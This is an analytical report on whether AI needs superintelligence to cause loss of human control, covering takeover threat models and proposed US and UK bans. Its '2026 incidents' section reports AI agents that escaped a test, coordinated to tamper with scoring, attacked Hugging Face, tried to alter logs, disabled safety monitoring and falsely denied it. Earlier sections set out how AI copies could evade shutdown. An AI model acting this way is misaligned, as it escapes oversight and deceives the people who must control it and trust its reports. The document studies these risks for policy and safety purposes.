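The $1.4 billion threshold comes from the American government's criterion for a cyberattack of national importance, adjusted for inflation. A case from December 2025 seems to be a deviation. Chin and colleagues describe how Kiro, an AI coding agent, deleted and rewrote the environment behind Cost Explorer, an Amazon cloud-computing tool, and caused a 13-hour outage. To do this, the agent needed permission to change the system but no special intelligence.

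Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see what researchers mean by loss of control. They found 40 relevant scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. The lowest estimate was about $30 billion, roughly twenty times the threshold for a deviation. These 12 scenarios therefore involve much larger losses than the outages and deleted files that AI agents have caused so far.

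Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence in their classification, so their chart can't show a disaster that is terrible but brief, or a fairly comfortable situation that people can never reverse. They also leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain.

Official definitions differ on whether a loss of control has to last. The EU's code of practice covers the risk of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues think this could cover a case in which an AI coding system wiped a company's database after the user had told it to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report's definition would exclude this case because regaining control was simple.

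### AI that is superhuman only at some things

Carlsmith's argument is the most careful attempt to get from AI short of superintelligence to a permanent loss. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
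- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model is good enough to represent what it would gain from having power over people.

AlphaGo plans, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith says his argument requires neither AGI nor superintelligence. The AI could be poor at many things, and it could consist of many smaller systems working together.

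He then gives six claims about what will happen by 2070, with a rough probability for each if the earlier ones are true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AI | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
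| Some of the AI in use seeks power and causes more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. In 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The original numbers imply about a 14% chance that power-seeking AI would cause trillion-dollar damage, but even then a 60% chance that people would stop it before it disempowered nearly everyone.

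Carlsmith raises several doubts about his own argument. Companies might not want AI that plans and understands power, since jobs such as translation don't seem to need those abilities. This doubt is weaker in 2026, because companies are building agents to carry out long projects. He also expects people to correct many failures. For example, a laboratory might shut down an AI after noticing that it had tried to open a Bitcoin wallet. Weaker systems are more likely to misbehave where people can catch them, which would warn developers before more dangerous systems arrive.

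But he doubts that warnings will be enough. A developer who penalises an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. More strategic systems would also give fewer warnings, whether or not they were safer, because they would be better at predicting when people would catch them.

The argument shows convincingly that trouble could start without superintelligence, but it is less convincing about how that trouble would become permanent. Carlsmith deliberately sets a low capability requirement and accepts that some systems that meet it might not be threatening even in large numbers. An AI that is better than anyone at hacking might cause enormous damage and still lose to governments that can cut its power supply. It would probably need a broader advantage or a great deal of help to go from causing a trillion dollars of damage to disempowering nearly everyone.

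### Hundreds of millions of human-level copies

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs no more capable than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. Training an advanced AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

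Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a similar, more recent estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects developers to be able to run millions of copies of an AI by about 2027, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Two million copies would do as much work as 20 million people at 10 times human speed, and as much as 200 million at 100 times. He adds that the physical world or slow software may hold them back.

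Karnofsky assumes, rather than argues, that the copies would turn against people, and asks who would win. One objection is that people could switch off the servers. He replies that the copies could persuade or pay human allies to rent servers for them, or pretend to do their normal work while they prepared. He admits that the details are speculative. Another objection is that rival companies and governments would have their own AI, creating a balance of power. Karnofsky thinks this would help only if those AIs sided with people.

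The forum post *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* doubts that anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers within a year, or find useful jobs for them in most sectors. That would slow the process, but the post still calls the conclusion plausible and suggests that it doesn't depend on such large numbers.

Coordination seems to be humans' bigger weakness. Eight billion people would be a formidable force if they all wanted the same thing, but they rarely do. Copies of one AI model might cooperate more easily because they have the same training, but copies with different jobs and instructions could also work against each other. At first, all the copies would depend on computers that somebody else owns, so their numbers would help them only while the owners kept them running or after they had found somewhere else to run.

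This argument may also depend on superintelligence. No single copy would be superintelligent, but a hundred million human-level workers who cooperated closely could count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and might outperform the tens of thousands of experts in Genewein and colleagues' threshold for ASI. Karnofsky shows that developers could reach that level by running more copies, without building a more intelligent AI.

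### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose control without any attack by AI. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people to keep them going. If AI takes over that work, these institutions could drift away from what people want, even if each AI system does what its owner asks.

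Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. If AI did most of the work, wages would make up a smaller share of income, and companies could make more of their money by serving other automated companies. People without property would then have little influence over what the economy produced.

Culture depends on people to create ideas and pass them on. Ideas that badly harm everyone who holds them have tended to die out with those people. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and chose what to show them, ideas could spread widely without doing people any good.

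Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can protest, strike or refuse orders. A state that taxed AI companies and relied on machines for administration and policing would need much less cooperation from its citizens. Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison, because rulers funded by oil often face less pressure to listen to their citizens.

Changes in one area could also speed up changes in the others. For instance, automated companies could use their wealth to influence the law and the media, which would make it harder for voters to slow automation down.

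*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of gradual loss "accumulative", as opposed to a quick, "decisive" takeover. AI would have to be good and cheap enough to replace people in most jobs, which probably means something close to AGI. It wouldn't have to be better than the best humans at anything.

Some early evidence shows how people can become dependent on AI and how they can reverse it. Chin and colleagues describe the case of Klarna, a payments company that reported in 2024 that AI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna reduced its workforce, then admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring again, which it could do because plenty of people still knew how to do the job. Chin and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors who regularly used AI during bowel examinations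 became worse at finding growths that can turn into cancer. If a whole profession lost its skills, a company or hospital would have no skilled people to hire.

Critics can reply that people would still own the companies and could still vote. Retired people do little paid work and rarely fight in wars, but they have great political influence in many democracies. Critics can also reply that obedient AI would make people better at protecting themselves, because anyone could ask an excellent AI adviser which policies threatened their influence and how to organise against them.

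These good objections make it much less likely that people would lose their influence without noticing. They don't fully solve the problem of competition, which affects countries as well as companies. A country that slowed automation might fear falling behind its rivals, so people could understand what was happening and still struggle to stop it. But anyone making the argument also has to explain why voters would fail to act while their votes still counted. Pensioners are a useful counterexample, although they live among workers who expect to retire and so have a reason to protect them.

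### What the 2026 incidents show

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's request. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of three investigators who spent a total of six days at the company.

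In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains that an agent set up a message board after concluding that it couldn't solve its task legitimately. About 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reason they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

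OpenAI lost control of where the agents could act and whom they could communicate with. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the control loop failed because OpenAI wasn't sensing what the agents were doing. Hugging Face lost control of some of its data.

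The investigators focused on the week from 7 to 13 July, but Greenblatt notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

OpenAI later reconstructed what had happened, partly because the records survived. The agents tried to alter the logs of their actions, but never managed to change the source of the transcripts in the data that Greenblatt and the other investigators studied. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an investigation, with help from the security company CrowdStrike, into why OpenAI's safeguards had failed and how to prevent a repeat.

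The incident shows that agents can escape control without being superintelligent if they have strong hacking skills, a way to communicate and enough persistence. It also gives some support to Karnofsky's assumption about coordination, since the agents cooperated within hours although nobody had told them to. But they were all taking the same kind of test, so cooperating helped each of them with its own task. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

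In October, OpenAI disclosed two more cases (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said that this could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The company found out about both cases, so the loss of control was temporary. They are still worrying because people can't recover from a failure they haven't noticed. Weakening a monitor may also take much less skill than defeating the people who would respond to its alerts.

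An investigator writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That could be true if the next systems are better at hiding what they do, as Carlsmith feared, but the October cases suggest that warnings are still coming.

### When would a loss be permanent?

People recovered from all these incidents, which supports the view that superintelligence still matters. On this view, weak AI can cause accidents and even disasters, but people will learn from them and regain control unless the AI is far more capable than they are.

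An AI might need an advantage over defenders to keep spreading. In an invented example, an AI has copied itself onto 1,000 computers, and the number of copies doubles every week before defenders remove some of them. If the defenders remove 60% of the copies each week, 800 are left after one week and about 107 after ten. If they remove only 40%, there are 1,200 after one week and about 6,200 after ten. The AI doesn't have to be more intelligent than people to spread this way, since ordinary computer worms can do it too. But defenders would fix the flaws it used and look for better ways to find it. To keep spreading for years, the AI would have to find new weaknesses faster than people using their own AI tools could fix the old ones.

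A METR review published in October 2026 supports part of this view. METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

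If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, whether a failure becomes a catastrophe depends heavily on capability. This is not very reassuring, because capabilities are rising quickly. METR's judgement also doesn't show that the danger begins only at superintelligence, since a model could be much more capable than Anthropic's July models and still be worse than people at many things.

A loss can also become permanent even if the AI doesn't remain more capable than people. Some harm is irreversible even if people regain control the next day, such as deaths in a pandemic that an AI helped to cause. But the standard for a permanent loss to humanity as a whole is much higher. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people live in many different places and conditions, so an argument for extinction has to explain why none of them would survive or adapt. It counts disempowerment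 as permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. Dependence on AI could cause this if people lost the skills and institutions they needed to manage without it.

People could also turn a small failure into a large one by the way they respond to it. Chin and colleagues imagine a government whose AI border-monitoring system becomes unreliable. The government sends troops to replace it, the neighbouring country takes this for aggression, and the two go to war. The original fault was small and repairable, and most of the damage came from the attempt to regain control.

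Stix and colleagues add that solving misalignment wouldn't remove the risk, because an AI with the right goals could still malfunction while running something essential. They recommend limiting what AI systems can reach and what they have permission to do, which helps whether the cause is a malfunction or a bad goal.

Superintelligence therefore isn't necessary for a serious loss of control, and probably isn't strictly necessary for a permanent one. But the weaker the AI, the more other things have to go wrong, such as people failing to notice the problem, depending too heavily on the system or responding badly. The judgements about recovery in this table are rough:

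| Route to loss of control | Capability the AI needs | Is recovery likely? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with too much access deletes or breaks something | That of present-day agents | Yes, usually within hours or days if people have backups |
| AI-written material overwhelms journals or courts | Passable writing | Yes, if institutions change their rules or add capacity |
| Agents escape from a test and attack other systems | Strong hacking skills and persistence, as in 2026 | Yes so far, but less likely if agents can disable monitoring or falsify records |
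| Agents seek power, as in Carlsmith's argument | Better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power, with planning and strategic awareness | More likely than not on Carlsmith's 2021 numbers |
| A huge population of copies turns against people | Roughly human level, with close coordination | Likely while people control the servers, unlikely once the copies have secure bases of their own |
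| Gradual disempowerment | Good and cheap enough to replace people in most jobs | Likely early on, but harder as people lose skills and influence |
| A hostile superintelligence takes over | Far above human level in virtually all domains | Unlikely |

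## What happens when laws and company goals are written around superintelligence?

A law meant to stop people losing control of AI has to specify which systems it covers. Since 2025, campaigners and lawmakers in the United States and Britain have tried to do this with the word "superintelligence". Most people can understand the word in a speech, but a developer facing prison would need to know whether it applies to a particular model.

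In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". The signatories ranged from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

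Three bills are more detailed. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Senate, 2025). A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, described in Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to Parliament. The campaign group ControlAI gives the text in *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

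| Text | What counts as superintelligence | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute statement | AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | Prohibit development until the two conditions are met | No legal force |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | AI that can work alone for long stretches towards broad objectives, match or exceed humans in most domains, *and* potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control | Require developers to take part in government testing | In a Senate committee since 29 September 2025 |
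| Sanders-Casar bill | AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, *or* can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Ban it permanently, and pause advanced AI until a new department sets rules | Introduced on 23 September 2026 |
| UK bill | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | Ban it, with sentences of up to life in prison | Presented to Parliament, not law |

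Neither American bill is close to passing. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill after its referral to committee, though Sen. Blackburn's office describes a package of AI legislation that includes a testing programme of the same name. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) says the Sanders-Casar bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Both bills will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Sanders and Casar were still promoting theirs at the start of December, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

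### Definitions by cognitive performance

The two American definitions use similar words but set different requirements. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a system has to meet all three conditions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, requires only one, which closely matches the bill's second condition and covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of domains. A system that answered every kind of exam question as well as a person, but did nothing between questions, would meet only the Sanders-Casar definition.

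Stan describes the introduced bill as covering systems that beat human performance, which is a higher threshold than matching it. A ban that also covered systems that match human performance would start at roughly AGI, well before superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

None of these definitions specifies how to list the tasks, and the American bills also don't specify which humans to compare the AI with. Suppose a model takes 100 tests. It beats the average adult on 85, a typical professional in the relevant field on 60, and the best person alive on 20. The Future of Life Institute's definition excludes this model because it requires AI to outperform *all* humans at most tasks. "Beats human performance in most domains" includes it if "human" means an average adult or a typical professional, but not if it means the best person. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the choice of comparison could determine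 whether someone goes to prison.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill avoids this problem because little in it depends on its definition of superintelligence. Developers of any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must take part in testing and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. Anyone who refuses, or who releases a system without complying, faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. The definition mainly affects what the Energy Department would tell Congress, including options for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly by nationalising its development.

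The Sanders-Casar bill also uses a computing threshold for its temporary pause, but ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Developers can calculate how much computing a model will need before they train it, but the threshold becomes a less reliable guide to ability as training methods improve. If methods became four times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 in two years, below both thresholds. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new threshold, but Congress would have to approve it.

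The U.S. Senate bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as any one of seven things, the first of which is an AI system behaving contrary to its instructions or programming. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes 150 words when its operator told it to stop at 100, but the Singapore Consensus requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. A broad definition does less harm in a testing programme than in criminal law, but a count of "loss-of-control scenarios" based on it would mix trivial errors with escapes.

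### Definitions by power

Under clause 3 of the UK bill, a system is a superintelligence if it can cause serious damage to the country's security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. The bill has no test of intelligence, and neither does the second half of the Sanders-Casar definition, which is about disempowering humanity.

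This changes the argument that people will lose control. With Bostrom's definition, someone has to show that an intellect far beyond the human level would also be able to overpower people, and much of the dispute is about that step. The UK definition removes the step, because a system counts as a superintelligence only if it threatens the state's control, just as a substance counts as a poison only if it is harmful. Quoting the bill's definition as evidence that very intelligent AI is dangerous is therefore circular, since whether such AI would meet the definition is still an open question.

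This may be a sensible trade for a lawmaker. The state has a strong interest in banning an AI that can disable the police, even if it is mediocre at mathematics, but no interest in banning a brilliant one that can't affect anything outside its computer. Defining the danger directly also means lawmakers don't have to choose and weight a long list of mental tests.

It creates other problems, though. A system's abilities depend on what people connect it to, and clause 3 doesn't specify whether to judge a model as it stands or with the best tools anyone might give it. No laboratory can fully test whether a system could defeat an army. "Circumvent" is also much weaker than "neutralise". Ordinary criminals circumvent the police every day, although the requirement of serious damage to national security rules out most such cases.

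Clause 3 doesn't require the AI to act on its own, either. The bill does require this for the warning-sign abilities it lists elsewhere, where any human involvement must be nominal or limited to carrying out the system's directions. An obedient AI weapon that let a foreign army overwhelm British forces could therefore meet the definition of superintelligence, even though this would be misuse rather than loss of control. The bill also binds the Crown, so the British government could not build such a weapon.

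### Is a leading model of late 2026 covered?

GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models, is a useful test case. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced the bill on the day OpenAI released the first Astra model, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems, but it fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A court could disagree with any of the judgements here.

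| Definition | Is GPT-6.2 Astra covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute statement | Not covered | It beats nearly everyone at some mathematics, but not all humans at most cognitive tasks |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Unclear | It can work alone on long software tasks, but its skill at open-ended work and its ability to change itself in ways that escape control are both debatable |
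| Sanders-Casar bill, by performance | Unclear | It probably beats an average adult at most written tasks, but not the best experts |
| Sanders-Casar bill, by power | Not covered | Nothing suggests that it could carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| UK bill, clause 3 | Unclear | Its skills could help someone break into government systems, but that may be far from making the authorities ineffective |

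The "unclear" verdicts have different causes. More testing could at least partly settle the doubt about the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Tests can't settle the doubt about the Sanders-Casar performance standard until somebody decides which humans to compare the AI with. Settling the doubt about the UK bill would require facts about the defenders as much as the model, because the same AI could overwhelm a badly protected government and fail against a well-protected one.

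The Sanders-Casar bill would come closer to covering the system under the September summary's wording, because the system would only need to match people. The summary also counts "undermining the U.S. government" as a form of disempowerment, which is much easier than disempowering humanity.

### Acting before the threshold

Both proposed bans reach back to earlier warning signs, called *precursors*. In practice these provisions would probably affect developers more than the bans themselves.

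The Sanders-Casar bill would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and a system with any one of them would be banned, even if the developer used it only inside the company. The first trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the ability to deceive people, to modify its own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

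The UK bill separates precursors into three kinds and treats each one differently:

- *Resources* are measurable inputs, starting with the specialised chips used for AI. The government could require large suppliers to record who uses their chips, how much and for what.
- *Skills* are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The bill names four: breaking into computers, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them.
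- *Accelerants* are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The bill names automated AI research, and anyone who intentionally worked on it would face the same penalties as someone who built a superintelligence.

The rules on skills could apply to a company that didn't intend to make its model better at hacking. Suppose it trains a model to write better programs, and the new model also turns out to be much better at breaking into computers. If an expert would call the improvement meaningful, the law presumes a substantial risk that the work could help to develop superintelligence. A prosecutor would still have to show that the company gave the risk too little thought, or went ahead when a reasonable developer wouldn't have.

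But if the company had also ignored the government's required precautions, and that failure was connected to the risk, this would prove recklessness unless the company produced evidence to the contrary. The precautions include filtering the training data and ensuring that training doesn't reward the listed skills. They also cover other abilities likely to improve those skills indirectly, which could easily include programming. A company convicted under the main ban could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

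Under the bill, research counts as automated only if an AI influences its aims, designs or methods without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage. A company could therefore use AI agents heavily and stay within the law by having staff approve every stage. The bill doesn't require the staff to understand what they are approving.

### Would the bans reach systems already in use?

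Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason that the Sanders-Casar bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies build today. The evidence is the sponsors' statement, when they introduced the bill, that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both traits. Schlangen allows that people could argue over whether today's AI "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also covers automating research, without a similar qualifier.

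Schlangen also objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do rather than for any harm it has done, and that criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Sentences could run up to 20 years. Although Casar wants to "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement), the bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it.

Schlangen seems to be right about what the bill covers. The sponsors would have difficulty telling a court that current models lack these traits after telling the public that they have them. This makes the title misleading, because a voter who heard "ban superintelligence" would probably picture a machine that doesn't exist yet, not a product that many people already use at work. Covering current models doesn't make the bill a mistake, since the sponsors openly want to stop work on the most advanced systems.

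The permanent ban on precursors is also hard to reconcile with the temporary pause. Once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written its rules, companies could apply for a charter to build advanced AI, but not if the AI had a listed trait. The sponsors' summary suggests that the department would resolve this by supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities. That may be hard to do without removing useful ones, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the goal is to exploit it or repair it.

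Other critics object more to the policy than to its wording. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, supports a federal AI agency and possibly a pause lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told reporters that the sponsors deserved credit but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. The British government has doubts about both the definition in the UK bill and the idea of a ban.

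### Why the sponsors don't want to wait for a precise threshold

The sponsors answer that a government that waits until it can identify superintelligence precisely will act too late. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Sanders's office, cites the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test, and stresses that the company took nearly two weeks to discover it. If developers can miss something that large in their own systems, a regulator is unlikely to notice the exact day one becomes superintelligent.

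The sponsors also point to the companies' own promises. Meta said it would "stop development" if it could no longer operate its technology safely, OpenAI said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. In the sponsors' view, none of them has taken meaningful steps to back up these promises. Casar told reporters that letting companies set limits based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

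The speed of AI development strengthens their case, because a developer may replace a model before a regulator can prove that it crossed a legal threshold. And if a system could overpower the authorities, they might not have proof of this until it was too late to act.

This is a good reason to set the legal limit below the danger point, but it doesn't justify a vague limit. Drink-driving laws work this way. Instead of deciding how drunk is too drunk for each person, most countries set a blood-alcohol limit that is lower than it needs to be for many drivers but that police can measure at the roadside. A computing threshold works a little like this, but "capacity to deceive humans" doesn't, because any model that can bluff at poker has some of it. The UK bill is drafted more carefully. It would let ministers specify tests and thresholds, and would require them to publish their reasoning and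 review it at least every six months. But it leaves the hardest part of the definition to regulations that nobody has written.

### What companies and politicians mean by the word

Companies began adopting superintelligence as a goal at about the same time campaigners began trying to ban it. In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was turning its aim beyond AGI to superintelligence "in the true sense of the word", a meaning close to Bostrom's.

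Meta uses the term more loosely. In July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, an assistant that would help people pursue their own goals, create things and be better friends. An intellect that greatly outperformed humanity could presumably do this, but so could a much less capable system. Calling it "personal" also assumes that each user would be in charge, and the argument about control disputes that assumption.

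In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced that the company would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He said the systems would tend to specialise in particular problems, such as those in medicine, and would not have a high degree of autonomy. A system confined to medicine would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, and is closer to Drexler's collection of limited services.

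The UK bill counts a system as a superintelligence only if it could threaten the state's control, while Suleyman's description of Microsoft's goal counts a system as *humanist* only if it stays in people's service. Because these traits are part of the definitions, neither definition can show whether the most capable AI will in fact be dangerous or obedient. A company could build a medical AI that Microsoft would call superintelligence but that would fall outside the UK bill's definition.

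President Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. According to Roll Call, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". In this sense, superintelligence already exists and countries are competing over it. The next day, Sanders urged Trump to agree with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on a ban on superintelligence, which would cover all AI if the word were used as Trump uses it.

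Even people who sign the same statement can mean different things by "superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the Future of Life Institute's call, said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. The institute's definition mentions only performance at cognitive tasks, so Fry's meaning was closer to the UK bill's. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another actor who signed, said that what big technology companies mean by "superintelligence" is AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes a fortune from advertising. Such products would not need superhuman ability.

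Such differences make it hard to know how much public support a ban has. Hardin reports a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Some of them may have been imagining a machine that could overthrow governments, and others a better chatbot. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from this that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that group would include anyone who was undecided and people who would be happy for companies to race under stricter rules.

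## Does the focus on superintelligence misdirect safety work?

A parliament that spends a month debating a ban on superintelligence has a month less for facial recognition and hiring software. Some critics think this happens on a large scale, and that worrying about superintelligence leaves people less safe. Their charge combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- The focus on superintelligence changes where attention, money or law goes.
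- It takes them away from something else.
- People end up worse off as a result.

More safety work on superintelligence doesn't show that other AI risks have been neglected. Even if they have, the choice may be a good one, because superintelligence might be the bigger danger.

### What the critics think is losing out

The complaint that superintelligence distracts from present harms is older than ChatGPT. Robert Hart's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (Undark, 2017) reviewed it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had called the subject "irresponsibly distracting". Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, wrote that a superhuman machine might be the biggest threat to the affluent white men who dominated the debate, but that AI already threatened people who faced discrimination. For example, software that predicts reoffending was twice as likely to wrongly flag black people.

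In 2023, the editors of Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* (2024) disputes. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) reports a similar warning from a committee of Britain's House of Lords, which wanted policymakers to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. But the committee also thought nobody could rule out a catastrophe, and noted that there were no early-warning indicators for one.

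The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the origins of talk about existential risk. According to *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), they trace it to seven related movements, including transhumanism, which aims to enhance human beings with technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. This history may help explain who funds the research, but it can't show whether the risk is real, because people can reach a true conclusion for reasons that others reject.

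James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), an essay for the magazine Noema, that predictions of superintelligence serve the companies building AI. Executives warn that superintelligence could destroy humanity but insist that it is coming anyway, which makes them look like the only people who can be trusted to build it. Investors, researchers and governments then act as if the prediction were true, and their money and work help make it true. O'Sullivan points out that experts have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century, which is soon enough to justify investing now but too distant for anyone to have to answer for being wrong.

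This describes some executives well, but it conflates two claims. Campaigners for a ban believe that superintelligence would be dangerous but deny that it is inevitable. Their proposals would stop the companies from building their most ambitious product, so the campaign doesn't seem to serve the companies' interests. A company's interest in a claim also doesn't make the claim false, just as fire is a real danger even though smoke alarm makers profit from the fear of it.

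Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, complain instead that the focus leads governments to neglect ordinary institutions. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades. They expect people to stay in control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and they think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They worry more about inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. They recommend *resilience*, meaning the capacity to absorb a shock and carry on.

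Their view has since moved a little. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. They argue that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. The executives therefore promise rapid cures for nearly all diseases, and the critics concentrate on slowing AI down. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence.

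### Do warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms?

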